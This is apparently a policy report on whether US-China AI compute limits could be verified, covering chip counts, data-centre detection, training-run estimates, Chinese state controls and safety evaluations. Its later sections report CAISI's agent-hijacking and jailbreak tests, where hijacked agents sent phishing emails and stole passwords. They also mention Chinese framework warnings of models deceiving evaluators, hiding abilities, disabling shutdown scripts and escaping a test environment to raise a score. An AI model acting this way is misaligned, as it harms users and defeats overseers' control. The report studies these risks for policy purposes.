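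Tracking could cover more of the computing that Chinese companies use abroad, which mostly runs on US-designed chips. ChinaTalk estimates that these companies rent about a million H100-equivalents. Including those, US-designed chips supply about two thirds of the computing available to them.

### Finding data centres from outside

An inspector who knows roughly how many chips exist still has to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that cooling equipment reveals a 10-megawatt cluster, which fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers is suspicious.

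The operator of a 1-megawatt data centre can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A program by the researcher Joshua Clymer for recognising data centres in satellite images also had more trouble with small sites. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Four is a very small sample, and the perfect detection rate for large sites does not show how many ordinary factories the program would mistake for data centres.

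The amount of computing that fits under 10 megawatts also depends on the chip. Epoch calculates that an H100 draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of server and networking power, so 10 megawatts would run about 6,800 of them. A B200 draws about 2.1 kilowatts but does roughly 2.5 times as much work, so 10 megawatts of B200s would match about 12,000 H100s. More efficient chips make a cluster of a given capability harder to see. If Ascend chips need more power for the same work, as Tom's Hardware suggests, a Chinese cluster built from them would be somewhat easier to find than one built from smuggled B200s.

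Electricity records can narrow the search, because AI data centres draw a steady load day and night while offices and shops do not. But aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably misses some Chinese facilities. Above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary commercial customers have loads of similar size. Outsiders can search satellite images without China's permission, but they would need the cooperation of Chinese utilities to obtain electricity records reliably.

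Documents help most with large projects, because small sites have fewer employees and need fewer permits, so they produce fewer records. Epoch AI finds candidate sites in public sources and confirms them with permits, company documents and satellite images. Trade statistics can also reveal hidden hardware shipments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap suggests that hardware moved without appearing in Malaysian export data, but it does not show which chips the servers contained or where they went.

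Deliberate concealment weakens all these methods, although intelligence agencies may be able to find sites that researchers using public data cannot.

### Estimating a training run

Outsiders usually estimate the size of a training run from two numbers, the model's parameters and the tokens (pieces of text) in its training data:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Computing the model's prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Only active parameters count because many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token.

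DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a good historical case because DeepSeek published unusually complete figures. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek also reported using about 2.66 million GPU-hours for this stage, on Nvidia H800s. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed throughout, the chips would have performed

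2.66 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The first figure is about 35 per cent of the second, which is normal efficiency for a large training run, so the two disclosures are consistent. If DeepSeek had used three times as many tokens as it reported in the same number of hours, its chips would have had to exceed their peak 16-bit speed. The check is imprecise because DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the peak is twice as high. It also cannot detect whether a developer has understated both tokens and hours by the same proportion.

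These figures also leave out what DeepSeek spent on earlier experiments and failed attempts while developing the model. That omission matters if an agreement limits a developer's total computing rather than the computing used in a single run.

DeepSeek's training run would have been hard to detect by satellite. The company said it used 2,048 H800 chips, which would draw about 3 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each, well below the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Those chips could finish the run in about 54 days. Yet the run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest of the proposed treaty caps, so enforcing such a cap would require access to developers' records or monitoring of the chips.

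### What developers disclosed in 2026

DeepSeek released its V4 model with open weights in April 2026. Anyone can count the parameters in the published files, which is a better check than most outsiders have on an American flagship model. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts V4 at up to 1 trillion parameters, with about 37 billion active. The active count matches V3's, so it is worth checking against the files.

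If it is right, each trillion training tokens would take about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and V4 would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP at about 45 trillion tokens. Outsiders cannot confirm from the files how many tokens DeepSeek used or which chips it trained the model on. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek adapted V4 to Huawei's Ascend chips and runs its own services on them, but a developer can train a model on Nvidia chips and then serve it on Ascends.

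Other Chinese disclosures in 2026 concerned overall capacity. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that limited production would be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028, according to World Journal. City News Service reports that Chinese AI services process around 500 trillion tokens a day. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the average model had 37 billion active parameters, this volume would require about a million H100s running at 20 per cent of their 8-bit peak. That is plausible given ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, but the result depends heavily on the assumed model size.

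American developers are no more open about individual training runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts, token counts or total training FLOP for their closed flagship models, so outsiders cannot apply the formula without guessing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates the computing capacity used by five American-owned developers from power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' reports. These estimates combine research, training and everyday use, so they do not give the size of any one run.

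Outsiders therefore know more about American developers' clusters than about Chinese developers' clusters, but the reverse is true for models. An agreement that capped training would need information about both clusters and models from both countries.

### The effects of the split and of commercial secrecy

The split has most clearly reduced what outsiders know about new chips. When Huawei relied on foreign suppliers, outsiders eventually learned how much it had obtained. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, and Epoch estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory. The equivalent production records for SMIC's dies and CXMT's memory are in China, so the more Huawei uses these suppliers, the more outside estimates depend on assumptions about yield.

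At present, however, there is more uncertainty about American chips. ChinaTalk's high and low estimates for smuggled chips differ by about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, compared with 540,000 for all Chinese-designed chips. Smugglers hide these chips because of export controls, and would do so even if Huawei had never designed a chip. The range for rented computing is wider still, at 1.2 million, and commercial secrecy is a large part of the reason. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would say.

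Secrecy also accounts for most of what outsiders do not know about training. Details of DeepSeek's V3 training run are public because DeepSeek chose to publish them. The run used Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's sales records would not have revealed it. Separate US and Chinese stacks do make such disclosures harder to interpret. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the Ascend 910C delivers 60 per cent of an H100's performance, although its specifications suggest about 77 per cent. If a developer reported training time in Ascend hours, outsiders would be less sure how many FLOP those hours represented than if it used Nvidia hours.

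If the US and Chinese stacks separated further, the main problem for outsiders would be estimating Chinese chip production. Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production. A 20 per cent error in that estimate would be 2.4 to 3.6 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the AI computing in China at the end of 2025.

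## What can the Chinese state control, and would it enforce AI commitments?

Chinese officials can ask companies how much computing power they own, rather than estimating it from factory yields and satellite images. The state also controls the land, electricity and licences those companies need. Beijing could probably enforce a limit on domestic computing far more easily than outsiders could confirm that it had done so. With most of these powers, however, officials can learn that chips exist and who owns them, but little about what the chips are computing.

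### Six levers over computing

| Lever | Main agencies | Legal basis | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and siting of data centres | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and its local branches | Energy Conservation Law, investment rules | Location, size and planned energy use |
| Power | State grid companies, NDRC, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Electricity Law, Energy Conservation Law | How much electricity a site draws |
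| Telecom and cloud operators | MIIT | Telecommunications Regulations | Who rents computing and how much |
| Computing-network platforms | MIIT, National Data Administration | Ministry plans and notices | Owner, location, type and number of chips |
| Chip purchases | NDRC, customs | Mostly unpublished guidance | Who buys which chips, and sometimes the stated purpose |
| Registration of public AI services | CAC | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Which services the public can use |

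The NDRC, China's economic planning agency, steers large data centres towards designated hubs, several in western regions with cheap power. Its local branches also review the energy use of big projects before construction starts. Officials could stop a new giant cluster by refusing the project, but the review gives them no control over chips that are already running.

Cutting off electricity would stop existing chips, and the state owns the companies that run the grid. Officials also inspect data centres' power use, but they check for efficiency. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展 2025 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2025), the city's plan for that year's energy inspections, includes data centres with 800 or more standard racks, which is about 2 megawatts at 2.5 kilowatts per rack. The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 drew about 3 megawatts, so one like it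 in Shanghai would qualify. MIIT's inspection handbook, *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), explains how to compare a site's total electricity use with what its computers consume, so a data centre training a forbidden model would pass if its cooling worked well.

The three main telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are state-owned and increasingly sell computing. In May 2025 they and a government research institute began building a test network to link their computing with other owners' scattered capacity, according to Liu's *中国工信部解读缘何力推算力互联互通*. A state operator holds its customers' records and can disconnect those customers if officials order it. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance run their own clouds, so officials would need to ask those companies for records. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to help police and security agencies protect national security and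 investigate crimes. Investigators who already suspected a particular training run could probably use the law to get its logs, but the law does not give regulators a routine view of every job.

### A register of chips, but not of their uses

Registration comes closest to what a compute agreement would need. In January 2025, following an instruction from MIIT, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told companies to register every computing centre above 100 standard racks on a national platform (*上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025). At 2.5 kilowatts per rack, the threshold is 250 kilowatts, enough for about 170 H100s. Satellite detection starts to become unreliable for centres below 10 megawatts, which is 40 times this threshold.

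Three national agencies then ordered a wider survey of facilities that were operating, under construction or planned as of 31 March 2025. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025) lists what companies had to report, including the number of chips, the share made in China, and how much of the rack space was in use, but not what the chips were computing. Companies could not normally change their figures after submitting them, and the city promised to trace false data to whoever supplied it.

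MIIT now intends to collect such data automatically. In January 2026 it ordered automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 mainland provinces and at major computing companies by the end of the year, according to a report for the state broadcaster (Wang and Sun 2026, *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作*). The stated aim is to match the supply of computing with demand. If the system works, officials could also notice a large cluster appearing or going offline without waiting for the next survey.

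A related scheme, MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划*, a 2025 plan for connecting computing centres, would give computing resources unique codes recording their owner, industry, location, type and specifications. This resembles the central chip register that the US Chip Security Act leaves optional. However, the plan covers only "public" computing, meaning capacity offered to other users, and joining can be voluntary. A 2026 notice from the Shanghai Municipal Data Bureau and Shanghai Communications Administration, *上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*, invited suppliers to apply to the city's platform and report the type and scale of their computing. The operator of such a platform should know how many chips each customer rented and for how long, but it has no such record for a developer training on its own private cluster.

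Chinese computing totals are also hard to compare. China had 90 exaflops of AI computing at the end of 2024 (one exaflop is a thousand petaflops), according to Huanqiu's *互联互通推动算力随需获取*. The speech on the National Data Administration's website put the total a year later at 1,590 exaflops. Lian (2026), in a newspaper of the national statistics bureau, reports 125 exaflops in the city of Hohhot alone, 96 per cent of it for AI. Hohhot is unlikely to have overtaken the whole country's total of eighteen months earlier, so the figures probably use different arithmetic precisions or definitions. A Chinese declaration under an agreement would be hard to interpret unless it specified both.

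The last lever in the table applies when a model reaches the public. A company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must register it with the CAC and undergo a security assessment. The 2023 rules exempt models that companies develop or use without offering them to the public in China. The CAC can keep a model off the market, but registration would not alert it to a dangerous model that a company trained but did not release.

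### Who may buy foreign chips

Beijing has exerted control most visibly through purchasing rules. The CAC warned about the H20 and, in September 2025, issued an order against another Nvidia chip. The authorities then told new data centre projects that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects individually.

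Most Chinese data centres have had some state funding, so the order could be very broad. But Reuters' two sources did not say which agency had issued it, and it was unclear whether it applied nationwide. At least one private company had to suspend a project in the north-west that was going to use Nvidia chips.

Beijing treated the H200 more flexibly. In January 2026 customs officials told agents the chip could not enter China. Later that month the government conditionally approved purchases of more than 400,000 by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200*. The conditions were still under discussion, and one source said they were too restrictive for buyers to place orders. MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) described one condition, a fixed 70:30 ratio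 of Nvidia to domestic chips. If the ratio applied to numbers of chips, companies buying 400,000 H200s would also have had to buy about 170,000 Chinese chips.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 that summer, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel). The NDRC had to approve each purchase. Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips per company, a figure also given in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), though Reuters reported 75,000. Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of the chips outside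 the mainland. They could use them in Hong Kong, where data-centre space and power are scarce.

By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 Nvidia chips each, while the 600,000 in Hong Kong still lacked import approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Officials had reportedly offered to approve limited quantities for training models, but wanted companies to run the finished models on Chinese chips. This is the only purchasing rule about how companies would use their chips, and there is no public account of how officials would check compliance.

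Eastland reports that Nvidia, not Beijing, ended the sales that month, and that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Beijing could still admit the chips in Hong Kong.

### How far the big companies complied

Chinese companies mostly did without H200s on the mainland because Chinese officials withheld approval, despite strong demand and American permission to buy the chips. The Standard reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by the end of 2025. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received 20,000, or 5 per cent of the 400,000 approved in January for them and Alibaba.

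Prices support this reading. CNA reported that by the end of October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. If buyers could easily have ignored the import restrictions, the chips in Hong Kong would have held the price down, though growing demand for AI probably also pushed it up.

But companies obeyed the import rule while still seeking foreign computing power. They rented Nvidia chips abroad, and some H200s entered China through intermediaries, although CNA's sources did not say how many. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. An AI agreement that restricted only one type of chip or one place would encourage similar substitutions.

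Controlling imports is also easier than enforcing most AI commitments would be. Customs officers can stop a shipment at the border. If Beijing promised to limit training runs, officials would have to supervise chips already inside China that companies could lawfully use for other purposes.

### The cryptocurrency mining ban

The 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is a better test of whether Beijing can shut down computing that is already running. Bitcoin miners use specialised machines to make trillions of guesses per second at a numerical puzzle, and the first to solve it earns new coins. Before the ban, Chinese miners ran warehouses of these machines where electricity was cheap, including in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Sichuan.

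In May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. Provinces ordered mines to close, and power companies cut off their electricity. In September the National Development and Reform Commission and ten other bodies banned new mining projects and told local governments to phase out existing ones. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance estimated China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining during this period.

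| Date | China's estimated share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75% |
| May 2021 | 44% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

Cambridge's figure of zero is almost certainly wrong. Cambridge inferred locations from the internet addresses of miners in a few mining pools, which are groups that combine their machines and share the earnings. Those pools covered only about a third of the world's mining, and a miner in Sichuan could appear to be elsewhere by connecting through a foreign server. Nobody could have built a fifth of the world's mining capacity in a month, so many of the miners who reappeared in September had probably been operating secretly all along, as Cambridge itself suggested. The data also ends in January 2022.

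Better evidence that the ban had an effect comes from the Bitcoin network itself. Its software sets the difficulty of the puzzle so that miners solve one about every ten minutes, and adjusts it roughly every two weeks. If 38 per cent of the machines suddenly stopped, the remaining 62 per cent would take

10 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 16 minutes

to solve each puzzle until the next adjustment. Anyone can observe this delay and calculate how much computing has disappeared, without knowing where it was. Cambridge reported a fall of 38 per cent worldwide in June 2021, nearly as large as China's whole share in May. Within weeks, then, Beijing had switched off most of an industry spread over several provinces.

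Cambridge's September estimate for what remained in China was about 30 million trillion guesses per second. If the machines used 50 joules per trillion guesses, a plausible average for the time, they drew about 1.5 gigawatts, as much as 150 AI clusters drawing 10 megawatts each. Apparently, either the state had failed to find that much computing despite its full access to electricity records, or local officials had tolerated it.

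Large AI clusters should be easier to close than cryptocurrency mines. A miner can hide a few dozen machines behind a factory's electricity meter, and they work just as well far from other miners' machines. Training a leading AI model usually takes thousands of expensive chips linked by fast connections. If a fifth of China's AI chips were hidden across hundreds of small sites, they would be much less useful for a large training run.

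In another respect, the mining ban was easier to enforce than a training limit would be, because any mining machine found running was a violation. An inspector who found 10,000 Ascend chips would still have to establish whether they were running a model for customers or training one above the limit.

### Would Beijing use these powers?

The mining ban and the H200 restrictions suggest that Beijing will enforce a policy it considers important even when doing so seriously harms Chinese companies. The ban closed a profitable industry, and the restrictions kept China's leading AI developers short of training chips. The country's largest AI companies are few, well known and dependent on the state for licences and electricity. If China's leaders concluded that some kind of AI development threatened their own security, they would have the means and a motive to stop it.

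In both cases, enforcement also served Beijing's other goals. Officials regarded mining as a financial risk and a waste of electricity, and refusing H200s helped Chinese chipmakers. But a limit on training would conflict with industrial policy, because MIIT, which runs the monitoring system, would have to restrain the clusters it has been promoting. Its plan for connecting computing centres calls for clusters of up to 100,000 chips of different designs, able to train models with as many as ten trillion parameters. A cluster of 100,000 chips running at H100 speed and 40 per cent efficiency would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in thirty days. With chips half as fast, it would perform 5 × 10²⁵, still well above the lower caps in proposed agreements.

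Local governments have similar interests, since officials who have spent public money to attract a data centre have little reason to look for violations there. The Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) sets a target of 100,000 petaflops of AI computing by 2027 and plans clusters of 10,000 chips in partnership with Xinjiang. Hohhot sets aside 128 million yuan (about $19 million) a year for its computing and AI industries, including vouchers that help companies pay for computing, according to Lian. Zhang and Xu (2026) report that the smaller city of Jiujiang subsidises both computing and the electricity for it.

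Local officials may even help to conceal violations. In 2023 a Chinese court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power, partly for supporting a large Bitcoin mining company. According to the court, he had told departments to falsify statistics and reclassify electricity use to hide the mining. The sentence shows how severely Beijing can punish local officials, but Xiao had supported the company for several years before his downfall. The case also shows that the electricity records a central regulator would rely on can be false.

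Military computing would be even harder to control. The Shanghai survey went to telecom, computing-infrastructure and cloud companies, and MIIT's connection plan covers only public capacity. Neither mentions the armed forces' own facilities, which a civilian ministry would struggle to inspect. Military users could also obtain computing through companies with no obvious connection to them. The US Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese company called New Matrix, but the *New York Times* found no sign of activity at its listed address, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Corporate records connected its owners to an investment firm under US trade restrictions, and two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front. This does not show that its customers were military. Chinese regulators could investigate such a company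 more easily than American regulators could, but they might not want to report what they found.

Even if Beijing fully enforced a commitment, it would have trouble proving that it had. The Shanghai notice on the 2025 survey prohibits anyone from disclosing the data. Much of what is known about the purchasing rules comes from anonymous sources, who sometimes could not say which agency had acted. Foreigners could see that the mining ban was working because Bitcoin's total computing power is public. AI training produces no comparable signal, so Washington could not verify from a distance a Chinese developer's claim that it had stopped a training run.

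### What Washington can compel at home

The US government has less direct control over domestic computing. Private companies own nearly all of the large AI data centres, and states, local authorities and utilities make most decisions about sites and power. The United States has no national register of AI chips, and no federal law limits the size of a training run.

Washington, however, has asked developers directly about their use of compute. In a 2023 executive order, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Beijing does not routinely collect that information through any of its six levers. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which a new administration can easily do when Congress has not written a rule into law.

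American companies can also fight a rule before it takes effect. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence package. The bill would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Its successor, the AI Overwatch Act, is in the 2026 package alongside the Chip Security Act and would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland.

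Once a federal rule is in force, the US government can demand records, prosecute executives and withhold export licences. American courts generally hear such cases in public, so Chinese officials could follow much of the process from Beijing. But a developer challenging a training limit could ask a court to suspend it, and the limit might not bind anyone for months. The Chinese government could impose the same limit overnight by sending an unpublished notice to a handful of companies.

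## Do Chinese and Western safety evaluations measure the same things?

Governments learn what AI models can do from evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities and behaviour. Even a complete count of both countries' chips would not show this. Chinese and Western laboratories now test for several of the same dangers, including help with cyberattacks and loss of human control. But they sometimes give different tests the same name and rarely test models under the same conditions, so comparing their scores usually can't show which of two models is more dangerous.

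### What makes two results comparable

Two evaluations are comparable if a gap between their scores comes from differences between the models, not between the tests. To make evaluations comparable, testers have to match seven things.

| Element | What the testers have to settle |
|---|---|
| Risk definition | Whether "persuasion", for example, means changing a person's mind or another model's answer |
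| Tasks | Which exercises to set, and whether the developer could have trained on them |
| Language | Whether to write the prompts in English, Chinese or both |
| Tools and effort | What software the model may use, how to prompt it and how long it may work |
| Access | Whether to test the downloaded model, the public service or a special version without safeguards |
| Scoring | What counts as success, and who judges it |
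| Threshold | What score should cause concern |

Suppose a laboratory in London sends 100 dangerous requests in English to two models. Model A refuses 90 and model B refuses 80, so A looks safer. A laboratory in Shanghai translates the requests into Chinese and changes nothing else. Model A, which had little safety training in Chinese, now refuses only 70, while B still refuses 80, so B looks safer. If both laboratories pass any model that refuses at least 75 requests, the London laboratory passes both models and the Shanghai laboratory fails A, even though neither has made a mistake.

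Language has had effects of this kind in real tests. In late 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, about politically sensitive subjects. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with 7 per cent in English. CAISI had expanded its question set since its previous tests, so these scores are not directly comparable even with its own earlier ones.

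The wording of a prompt can also change a ranking. Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, supplies a prompt telling the model how to lay out its answers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used this prompt for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10 per cent lower without it. On one of those tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 97.1 per cent, so the prompt alone may have put GLM-5.2 ahead.

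### Who does the testing

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. It is the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Its other tasks include assessing the state of international AI competition and looking for foreign influence in "adversary" systems. The Commerce Department also runs the chip export controls, so Chinese officials have little reason to see CAISI as neutral.

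The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body in the British technology ministry, tests leading models with their developers' cooperation, often before release. It also publishes Inspect, the software CAISI uses to test agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools). Shared software makes American and British results easier to compare.

China divides this work among several organisations. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, describes itself as the counterpart of the Western institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it is a network of existing Chinese institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. When they wrote, it did not appear to be set up to test models itself.

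Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, does test them. It worked with Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing and Singapore, to publish a framework for managing frontier risks, meaning severe risks from the most advanced models. Concordia also runs its own platform for monitoring these risks. In November 2026, Concordia and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), so one of China's main outside assessors has also worked closely with a company whose models need assessing.

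The standards committee TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance, turns such ideas into official guidance and technical standards. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a standards working group whose vice-chairs include officials from a Ministry of Public Security research institute, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*. Tests that begin as research in Shanghai could therefore make their way into Chinese standards. Other Chinese groups are also building tests, including *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a frontier-risk benchmark led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

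### Which risks each side counts

Western developers' frameworks focus mainly on whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind (2025) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. If a model reaches one, the company reviews the evidence that it has made the risk manageable before releasing the model. Another developer's framework, available on the website of the American evaluation group METR (2025), covers four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

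Western practice is uneven, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18 per cent. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached only 54 per cent. China would therefore struggle to align its tests with a single Western standard.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, covers many of these concerns, including the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction. It also describes a future model that suddenly becomes much more intelligent, then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. The 2024 framework included an earlier version of that scenario, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Brian Tse, who runs Concordia, told Reuters that Chinese and American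 experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and prioritise them differently.

The next version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), supports his view. It warns of behaviour that also worries American safety researchers, such as models deceiving their evaluators, hiding their abilities or disabling the script meant to shut them down. It also mentions a model that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve its score, which resembles the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

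But TC260 also uses "safety" to cover many other risks. Its list of risks includes foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews, a South Korean outlet, points out that the list also covers threats to state ideology, loss of cultural diversity and strain on carbon targets.

The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* explains that Framework 3.0 is guidance. The binding tests come from China's rules on public AI services and mostly concern content. TC260's 2024 technical standard calls for a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of unacceptable output, from subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy. When assessors sample the answers, at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it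 should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Because these tests cover what a model says and not what it can do with tools, a model that is highly capable of hacking could still pass.

| Risk | Western frontier frameworks | China's Framework 3.0 | China's mandatory content tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Not as a capability |
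| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Not as a capability |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manipulation | In some | Yes | Only through banned content |
| Politically forbidden content | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of foreign chips and software | No | Yes | No |

Western frontier frameworks leave out political content, but CAISI tests for it and scores answers in the opposite direction from Chinese regulators. CAISI counts agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points as a fault, while the Chinese standard penalises answers that undermine the socialist system or national unity. CAISI would therefore mark a model down for giving Beijing's official account of Taiwan's status, which the Chinese standard would accept. Better testing methods could not reconcile the two scores, so a joint testing programme would be better off leaving political content out.

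### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

In its first big comparison, in September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

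The differences in security were larger. CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material the models were working on, a technique called agent hijacking. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as those built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. The same DeepSeek model then answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

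China had good reason to question these results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that the report showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI had also chosen the American models for comparison and helped write some of the private tests, which Chinese researchers could not inspect. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and because DeepSeek publishes its weights, a Chinese laboratory could rerun the public tests and check CAISI's scores against its own.

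CAISI addressed some of these objections in its later work. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which the Chinese model did well. It gave each model the same token budget and agent software. To check that it was running V4 correctly, it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test. It also reported a result that favoured DeepSeek, finding that V4 cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

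Even so, V4 appeared to match American models released about two months earlier by DeepSeek's figures and about eight months earlier by CAISI's. The choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement, as a comparison of V4 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 shows.

| CAISI test | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | Yes | 97% | 92% |
| Olympiad-level science (FrontierScience) | Yes | 74% | 72% |
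| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 32% | 46% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 46% | 63% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 60% |

V4 roughly matches or beats Opus 4.6 on the mathematics and science questions but falls well behind on both non-public tests. DeepSeek may have trained on material resembling the public questions, which would raise its scores without making the model more capable elsewhere. But V4 also does badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so part of the gap probably comes from a real weakness on longer tasks.

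CAISI combines such results into one rating by a method from school examinations, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a rating of 1,260 and V4 has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of

10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14.

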